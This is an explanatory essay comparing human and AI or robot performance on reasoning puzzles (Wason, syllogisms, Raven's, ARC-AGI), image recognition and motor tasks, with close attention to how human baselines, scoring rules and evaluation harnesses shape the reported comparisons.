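For reading and transcription, matching people is a reasonable goal. It is a poor goal for some logic puzzles, because most people fail them.

The best-known test of if-then reasoning is the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

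Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4. In Wason's studies, fewer than 10% chose correctly. Someone who tossed a coin for each card would be right one time in 16, or about 6%, so people do little better than chance on this version.

People do far better on Wason's selection task when the same logic appears in a familiar setting. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students to imagine being a police officer checking that anyone drinking beer is over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, the age 22 and the age 16. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old.

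Familiar content can also lead people astray. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" is valid, although the conclusion is false. "All dogs are animals; some animals are pets; therefore some dogs are pets" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the pets might all be cats. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, told students to judge only whether the conclusion followed. The students accepted these shares of the arguments:

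| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The students answered correctly about 90% of the time when belief and logic agreed, but only about 43% of the time when the two conflicted, which is worse than guessing. They did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which 71% wrongly accepted.

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which contains many more sentences about flightless penguins than about flying ones. A model might therefore favour plausible conclusions too. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (2024). They gave several models and a group of people syllogisms, selection tasks and simple inferences, and varied whether the content agreed with common knowledge,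 conflicted with it or consisted of nonsense words. They wrote new problems because the classic ones appear in many textbooks.

Much like people, the models were more accurate when the content supported the logic. Their confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to respond. But on the selection task, the larger models did much better than people and made different mistakes.

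"Human-level" can therefore mean that a model is right as often as people are, or that it makes the same errors. A psychologist looking for a model of human thought might want the second. An employer who needs someone to check contracts wants neither, because a clerk who accepts 71% of bad arguments with agreeable conclusions is a poor standard.

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape et al., 2024) found that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family were more logical than both the smaller ones and people, though even the largest made some of the systematic errors that people make. Reasoning models have gone further. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero out of two points for deduction and GPT-5 both points. That score covers deduction in general rather than arguments that conflict with belief, so it doesn't prove that the effect of content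 has disappeared. But it is hard to argue that a model with full points is worse at deduction than the typical adult, given the errors that typical adults make.

### Matrix problems

The matrix problem, a typical test of induction, is usually a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. For instance, the number of dots might increase along each row while the outline changes from circle to square to triangle down each column.

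The best-known set of matrix reasoning problems is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Bors and Stokes (1998) gave the advanced version, which has 36 problems, to 506 first-year students at the University of Toronto. The students solved 22 on average, or about 62%, with a standard deviation of 5.6. A general sample of adults would probably score lower.

Early results for language models depended heavily on how researchers presented the problems. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu converted matrix problems into grids of digits that could be given to a model as text. OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on these problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell made small changes to the problems. When the missing entry was not in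 the last position, GPT models did noticeably worse, while people did about as well as before. The original score evidently depended partly on the familiar layout.

Models did even worse on tasks with pictures. The models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues placed at the 98th percentile or above for verbal comprehension scored between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles for perceptual reasoning, the part of the Wechsler test that includes matrices. In a person, a gap that wide would probably lead to a referral to a neurologist. Much of the models' difficulty may have been in seeing the figures rather than finding the rule. GPT-5 did better a year later, but Hendrycks and colleagues still gave it only two points out of four for induction.

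### The ARC-AGI puzzles and the people who tested them

The ARC-AGI tests also require people to find hidden rules, but their designers tried to make every puzzle new. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019 with Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests and offers prizes for solving them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

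In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple puzzle might show several grids with closed loops, each next to a copy in which the inside of every loop is yellow. The puzzles require ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside, but no language or specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average solving time at about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 for the second.

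ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do, what the rules are and how to win, and then carry out a plan. Each game, which the foundation calls an environment, has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

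People find these puzzles harder than the slogan suggests. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On average, participants solved 76% of the training set and 64% of the harder evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 people with no special training. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, they averaged 60%, and at least two people solved each task within two attempts.

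*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested 458 people at a centre in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. They came from the general public and varied in age, education and income. Each person got one attempt at each environment and $5 for every one they solved, and nobody told them the study was related to AI. About ten people tried each environment, though some had more. ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two people completed every level.

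This is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of the environments. Somebody did solve each one, but the foundation revised or discarded any that too few people could solve, which guaranteed this result. The threshold was also fairly low. An environment that only one adult in five can solve still has a 62% chance of being solved by at least two people out of ten.

This is far from a typical score. The foundation published data on 342 attempts at the 25 public environments, and 145 of them (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried the environment called r11l solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The foundation made the private environments harder than these.

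### How the ARC-AGI-3 score works

A machine's ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many moves it needs. For each level, the foundation divides the median number of moves among the people who completed it by the machine's number of moves, then squares the result. If the human median is 10 moves, a machine that also takes 10 gets 100% for the level, one that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Using fewer moves than the human median earns a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so a machine that completes only the first three of five levels, at the human pace, gets 40% for the environment.

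ARC Prize first used the second-best person as its reference point. It changed to the median because a single lucky early choice could set a standard that later players couldn't match however well they reasoned. It says the scoring changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The median is still stricter than it sounds because it excludes people who got stuck on a level, so a machine that scores 100% matches the typical person who succeeded.

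Putting "humans, 100%" beside a machine's score is therefore misleading, because the human figure shows whether anyone could finish, while the machine's score measures how efficiently a particular system played. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI scored the published human games the same way as the machines' games and estimated that human testers averaged 48% on the public environments. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but this one is close to the 42% of attempts that ended in a full solution, and it is a much better reference point for the typical adult than 100%.

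### From 5% to 100%

The table follows the leading systems through the three versions. A dash means that the sources used here give no figure.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | — | — |
| o3 (2025) | 41%, on its low setting | 3% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | — | 37.6% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | — | — | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
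| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | — | — | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for machines the longest. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. According to ARC Prize's 2024 results, GPT-4o, a much larger and more general system, scored only 5%, while the best prize-winning entry scored 53.5%. Chollet and his colleagues attribute the later jump in scores to models that reason at length before answering.

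Machines passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2 much sooner. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a task, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 a task. Both were below the human average of 60%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

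A system that does well on the older versions of ARC-AGI may not do well on the newest. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026, but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same three tests. Five days later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3. A statement about what "AI" can do on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore be wrong by almost 100 points, depending on the system.

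Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, for example taking 3 to mean green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. The private puzzles in the first two versions were also similar enough to the public ones that a developer could generate millions of lookalikes and train a model on them.

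The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 environments unlike the public ones to prevent this, but practice might still help. The Decoder compared the results with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on puzzles of the same genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic's training data contained.

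### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same private environments but different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game, passes its moves back and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both versions. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, it uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary.

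OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. The harness ARC Prize used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out the game again at each turn from a list of its past moves and some short notes, without the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

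OpenAI lets users set how much reasoning Astra does, from none to "max", but the harness affected its results more.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, all six scores are within about three points of each other. In the standard harness they differ by up to 45 points, and low reasoning effort scored worse than no extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at full effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The outlet also admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from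 the software around the new model.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a neutral interface that treats every company's model alike, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. But the harness doesn't isolate the model, because a score depends on how well the model takes notes for later moves, when it no longer has its earlier reasoning. That is a real skill but an odd one to require. The people in San Francisco remembered their thinking between moves, so the adapter is fairer for comparing models with people.

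Some additions are more defensible than others. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using a few of the public environments. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment, tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. Much of the first score evidently reflected the researchers' intelligence rather than the model's. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, judges additions by their purpose. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that companies with different settings may not be competing on equal terms, and asks them to report the settings and the cost.

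The same question arises when a model can write software. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict how guards would move. The human players had no computer to program, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, but acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Memory seems different from a calculator, because nobody would test a person without memory.

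Astra probably outperformed the typical tester even in the standard harness. It scored 62.7%, while OpenAI estimates that people scored 48% on the easier public environments. With the adapter and the max setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The score counts only moves, however, and ignores any thinking between them and the money spent. Running Astra at its best setting cost $18,817 for the 55 environments in the set, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as the people it beat.

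GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, so no later model can score higher. *Results* gives each model a single score, and a reader would need to know which harness produced it before comparing it with Astra's 62.7%. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence, and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real problems.

### Above, near or below the typical adult

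The best systems clearly outperform the typical adult in reading speed, vocabulary, and transcribing clear speech. They also do better on abstract logic, where people score low, and on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading systems outperform the typical adult at least when they can keep their reasoning between moves, but many cheaper models released in the same months score far below the typical adult.

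Software and people are more closely matched at transcribing casual conversation. By 2017, software was near the level of professionals on telephone calls, which probably put it above the average person, but careful transcribers were still much better on calls between friends and relatives.

The weakest results are older. Models did very badly on picture-based reasoning in 2024. In 2025, GPT-5 got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. Playing ARC-AGI-3 requires a very similar skill, so the zero for adaptation is probably out of date. GPT-5 also got no points for avoiding made-up facts. Most adults know less than GPT-5, but they are often better at recognising when they don't know something. Neither a vocabulary test nor a grid puzzle would show that difference.

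## Vision and movement: human levels and machine results

Giving people and machines the same test is harder for vision and movement than for language, because the tests involve eyes, limbs and physical objects. Machines have beaten people at sorting photographs, playing table tennis and running, but each result depended heavily on the setting and on which people the machine faced. In early 2026, leading AI models still did worse than six-year-olds on simple visual puzzles.

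### How psychologists measure vision

Adults recognise everyday objects almost perfectly when they have no time limit, so psychologists shorten the view or degrade the picture to get a useful range of scores. In a 1996 experiment by Simon Thorpe and colleagues, 15 people saw each photograph for 20 milliseconds and had to release a button if it contained an animal. They were right 94% of the time. Experimenters often show a patch of random noise straight after the picture to stop people from continuing to process the fading image. If the exposure lasts about 200 milliseconds or less, people also have no time to move their eyes to another part of the picture.

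*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used data from an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and image-recognition networks 54%. The short exposure suits this comparison because most of the networks process a picture in a single pass, without returning to it.

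Mental rotation is a different visual ability, which psychologists class as spatial. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of drawings of figures made from cubes, and asked whether each pair showed the same figure from different angles or two mirror-image figures. People took about one second when the drawings had the same orientation and more than four when one was turned 180 degrees. The time rose steadily with the angle, as if people were turning the figure in their heads at about 60 degrees a second.

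A machine's accuracy on these pairs is easy to compare with a person's, but its response time is not. People take steadily longer as the angle between the figures grows, which is evidence about how they solve the problem. A graphics program could turn a figure by 10 or 180 degrees in the same fraction of a millisecond. A machine whose response times don't rise with the angle may be just as accurate as a person while using another method.

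### The ImageNet human baseline

The best-known claim that machines see better than people comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, research groups competed each year to sort its pictures into 1,000 categories, using programs trained on about 1.2 million examples. A program could guess five categories for each picture, and its *top-5 error* was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched the official label. The winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

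In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) sought a human score to compare with these results. They built a web page that showed a picture next to a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised.

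| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures | 500 | 100 |
| Test pictures | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same pictures | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The widely quoted human error of 5.1% is the score of one man, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. At the reported pace of about a picture a minute, the test took him about 25 hours. The second annotator made about half of their mistakes by overlooking the correct category in the list. In 2014 the same program made slightly more errors than Karpathy, who had practised, and half as many as the second annotator.

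A few months later, researchers at Microsoft reduced the error to 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) presents this as the first published result to surpass people on the challenge. The error was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's. Because he labelled only 1,500 pictures, his score has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so another sample could easily have given him 4.5% or 5.7%. The Microsoft researchers warned that their result did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general.

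That warning was right because most of Karpathy's mistakes came from gaps in knowledge or memory rather than failures of sight. Russakovsky and colleagues traced 37% of his mistakes to fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 dog breeds in the list, and 24% to not knowing that a category was available. GoogLeNet made few errors over dog breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. Karpathy made no errors of that kind. The program also struggled with photo filters, sketches, statues and plush toys, which caused him little trouble.

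Getting below the 5.1% error rate showed that a program could learn the names of 1,000 categories, many of them obscure, about as well as a practised person. This was a big improvement on the 28.2% error rate of five years earlier. But it was weak evidence that a program could handle the everyday vision a robot needs, where objects may be half hidden, badly lit or a few pixels wide.

The official labels are another problem. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of the pictures, people judging which labels fitted chose some other label at least as often as the official one. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but only one of them counts as correct. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem but does not remove it. As a program approaches a perfect score, a larger share of its remaining "errors" are reasonable answers.

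Making a test harder by keeping only the pictures that programs get wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the pictures in a collection are mislabelled, and a program fails on 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Its failures then include equal numbers of mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures (each 4.75% of the collection), so half of the new test is mislabelled. Something similar seems to have happened with ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures drawn from several sources. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of its pictures have a wrong label. The figure is rough because it rests partly on a single annotator who found many pictures unclear. Correcting for that annotator's measured errors raises it to 44%. Even at 36%, a low score on the test is poor evidence that a model sees worse than people do.

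### Whether networks and people fail on the same pictures

Two test-takers can each get 80% of pictures right and still fail on completely different ones. Geirhos and colleagues measured how far errors coincide. They first calculate how often two observers would agree by chance, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, if their errors were unrelated:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

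Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. If both are 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. They then work out how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the observers achieve:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two observers in fact agree on 84% of the pictures, their error consistency is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their errors coincide no more than expected by chance.

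For the pictures with one object's shape and another's texture, the average consistency between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was 0.068. CORnet-S, a network whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. The two networks agreed with each other far more than people did, at 0.711. Progress on ImageNet did not help on these pictures, since AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, was slightly closer to people than either of them, at 0.080.

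Two systems that fail on unrelated pictures are probably using different methods, but if they fail on the same pictures, they may share a method or the pictures may be bad. The ImageNet counts illustrate the second possibility. Karpathy and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 of the 1,500 pictures, when unrelated errors would have given about five, and by the formula their consistency is about 0.30. For the two human annotators, on the 204 pictures that both labelled, it is only 0.23. Wrong labels and crowded scenes probably misled both Karpathy and GoogLeNet, and the second annotator had practised less, so these figures are weak evidence that Karpathy saw more like GoogLeNet than like his colleague. A sample of 204 pictures is also too small to give a precise figure.

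Distorted pictures with clear labels avoid most of this trouble, which makes the low values from Geirhos and colleagues more convincing. But their sixteen standard networks were all trained only on ImageNet. In a 2021 follow-up, Geirhos and other colleagues found that networks with much larger training sets made errors more like people's, though a gap remained. When a machine works beside people, different errors can be useful because each can catch what the other misses, but they also make it harder for people to predict where the machine will fail.

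### Visual puzzles that children can solve

Newer AI models, which researchers call *multimodal*, accept pictures as well as text and can answer questions about them. Some can explain a scientific chart, so it was surprising that they did so badly on puzzles from early childhood. Two groups published tests of this kind in January 2026.

| | Content | Human score | Leading model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
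| BabyVision | 388 questions of 22 kinds | Adults: 94.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 49.7 |
| KidVis | 10 kinds of task | Children aged 6 to 7: 95.3 | GPT-5: 67.3 |

*BabyVision* (2026) tests skills such as telling similar shapes apart, tracking a line and judging how objects fit together in space, using questions that need as little language as possible. The best model scored below both six-year-olds and adults. In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided early vision into six abilities: concentration, tracking, discrimination, memory, spatial understanding and closure (recognising an incomplete figure). They found that scores did not rise steadily with model size.

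BabyVision suggests that the models rely on language to make up for weak vision. This could fail on a task such as finding where one line in a tangle ends. A person can trace the line with a finger, but it is almost impossible to describe the tangle precisely enough for a listener to work out the answer. A chart is much easier to describe because it has titles, labels and numbers. The explanation fits the results, as well as the very low perceptual reasoning scores that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues reported in 2024.

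I would be careful about using these figures to describe machine vision now. The researchers chose tasks they expected to be easy for children and hard for models, so the averages don't represent visual ability as a whole. With human scores near 95, the tests also cannot show whether a model is better than most adults. The models tested are old by the field's standards, given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in the following months. The more lasting lesson is that a model's skill with charts and diagrams did not predict its skill at following a line, whereas an adult's would.

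### Aiming, dexterity and reaction time

Psychologists have precise measures for simple movements. Fitts's law, which Paul Fitts published in 1954, predicts how long a person takes to reach a target:

MT = a + b log₂(2D/W)

MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the *index of difficulty*, measured in bits. The constants a and b depend on the person and the equipment, and an experimenter finds them by timing many movements.

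Suppose a target is 10 mm wide and 160 mm away. Then 2D/W is 320 / 10 = 32, which is 2⁵, so the index of difficulty is 5 bits. If a is 100 milliseconds and b is 100 milliseconds per bit, the movement will take 100 + 5 × 100 = 600 milliseconds. Either halving the target's width to 5 mm or doubling the distance to 320 mm raises the difficulty to 6 bits and the time to 700 milliseconds. People slow down for small targets because their movements are imprecise and they need time to correct them.

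A factory robot has much less need to do so. Suppose it knows exactly where the target is and positions its arm to within a fraction of a millimetre. If it speeds up for half the distance and brakes for the other half, both at a rate A, the time it needs is

T = 2√(D/A)

At 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of a falling object, the robot covers 160 mm in 0.18 seconds. The formula does not include the target's width, so the robot reaches a 5 mm target as quickly as a 10 mm one. It is more than three times as fast as the person in the example, and its advantage grows as the target shrinks. These results assume that the robot has been given the target's location. If it has to find the target first, as a person does, most of the difficulty is in finding it, which the formula leaves out.

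Manual dexterity has standard tests too. In the Purdue Pegboard, people put small pins into rows of holes for 30 seconds at a time. The Box and Block Test is simpler and measures larger movements. A partition divides a box in half, with 150 wooden cubes, each 2.5 cm wide, on one side. The person has one minute to carry as many cubes as possible over the partition, one at a time and with one hand. Virgil Mathiowetz and colleagues gave the test to 628 healthy American adults and published norms in 1985. With the right hand, men aged 20 to 24 moved 88 blocks on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Men aged 75 and over moved 63, with a standard deviation of 7.1.

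A robot that moved 75 blocks would rank at about the 7th percentile of the young men and the 95th percentile of the old men. It would take 0.8 seconds per block, including the return trip, while an average young man takes less than 0.7.

The simplest measure is *simple reaction time*, the time a person takes to press a button after a light appears. David Woods and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults and found an average of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting delays in the computer equipment. A camera and a computer can respond many times faster, so the test has little use for measuring machines, but it helps explain their advantage in fast sports.

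### A robot takes the Box and Block Test

Some roboticists have borrowed these clinical tests. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015) describes a team's use of the Box and Block Test on a PR2, a research robot with two arms and simple grippers. Working on its own, the robot chose a random spot over the box, reached down and closed its gripper. If the gripper closed completely, it had caught nothing, and the robot tried another random spot. Otherwise it carried the block across and let go. The team ran ten two-minute trials. The human norms are for one minute, so each trial's total has to be halved before comparing it with them.

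The random rule works because the box is full of identical cubes, so at the start almost any spot will do. It would be useless for finding a key in a drawer. A person who moves 88 blocks in a minute can nearly always find the key too, which is why therapists can use the test to judge how a patient's hand will cope with daily life. For a robot using this rule, the score would predict almost nothing about other tasks. Sühr and colleagues raised the same problem about bar exams.

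Roboticists have therefore designed broader tests, but those have other weaknesses. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (2026) reviews several of them. One has 50 tasks, from static grasps to moving an object within the hand, but it mostly records only success or failure and does not require every laboratory to use the same objects. Another puts 24 tasks, such as fastening parts and solving puzzles, on a standard board, which makes results easier to compare but also makes it easier to tune a robot to one set of objects.

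### Table tennis

Researchers can use table tennis to compare robots with people on an existing scale, because players already have rankings. Players have little time to respond, since a ball travelling at 10 metres a second crosses the 2.74-metre table in 0.27 seconds, hardly longer than a simple reaction takes. Good players cope by reading the opponent's movements before the ball leaves the racket.

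Google DeepMind tested a robot arm at table tennis against 29 people of varying skill. The robot played autonomously, under slightly altered rules because it could not serve. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that it won 45% of its matches overall. It won all its matches against beginners, 55% against intermediate players and none against advanced players. Its share of the points fell less sharply, from 72% against beginners to 50% against intermediate players and 34% against advanced players. This result is unusually informative because it places the robot within a range of human ability, at the level of an intermediate amateur, instead of comparing it with one champion.

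Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, has an arm on a sliding base, with eight joints in all, and plays without human control. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). The elite players were amateurs who practised about 20 hours a week. NDTV's *This Robot Can Defeat Elite Table Tennis Players In Real Time* reports that Ace won seven of 13 individual games against the amateurs and one of seven against the professionals.

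Sony's engineers then improved the motors, serves, simulated practice and vision system. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists the results of nine sessions of best-of-three matches against professionals the following spring.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (woman), first session | 32 | 75% | No |
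| Ono (man) | 296 | 0% | No |
| Shiomi (woman), second session | 32 | 100% | No |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 100% | Yes |

Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026) reports eight of nine, possibly because Shiomi played twice. Both counts include Ryuzaki among the beaten players, although he won two-thirds of his matches.

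Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals with the Japanese women's team, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The table supports her estimate for women better than her estimate for men, since Ace lost most of its matches against a man whose best ranking was 99 and every match against a man who had never ranked above 296. But the table covers few matches, and Ace was changing from month to month.

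The conditions differed slightly from those of a real match. For safety, players could not enter the robot's side of the court, and players and robot did not change ends. Sony AI also lists several games that ended 11–10, although international rules require a two-point lead. The professionals were playing Ace for the first time, and Hirano said she could not play the usual mind games with an opponent that had no emotions. Unfamiliarity may not have been the main reason for the losses, since Shiomi did worse in her second session than in her first, but Ace may also have improved in the three weeks between them.

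A bigger difference is how Ace sees. It follows the ball with nine synchronised cameras and three vision systems and detects it in about 8.5 milliseconds, while a human player has two eyes and has to move them. This raises the same problem as the harnesses in ARC-AGI-3, because equipment around the player supplies part of the performance. The matches are good evidence that a robot can move and choose shots at a professional level, but not that it could do so with a human view of the table.

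Humanoid robots had similar help at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, where 12 teams entered the table tennis event. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots had no vision system of their own and relied on ten motion-capture cameras mounted around the table. One robot, playing without remote control, rallied with an Olympic champion in a non-competitive exhibition at the opening ceremony.

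### Running

Robots improved even faster at running. The table compares the best humanoid results of 2026 with human records and the robots' results a year earlier.

| | Robots, 2026 | Human world record | Robots, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | About 57 min | 2 h 40 min 42 s |
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 21.50 s |

Lightning, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor, ran autonomously and won the half-marathon in Beijing in April. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds under remote control, but it placed behind Lightning because the scoring favoured autonomy, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). Only about 40% of the robots in the race steered themselves.

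The course had turns and uneven ground, but the robots did not share it with the human runners, who were on a parallel track to prevent collisions (Jacobs, 2026, *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record*). The robot Lightning crashed into a railing a few metres from the finish, and people had to help it up. *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (BGR, 2026) reports that crashes happened throughout the race and that the rules allowed teams to pick up fallen robots. Reliability was still much better than in 2025, when only six of 21 robots finished.

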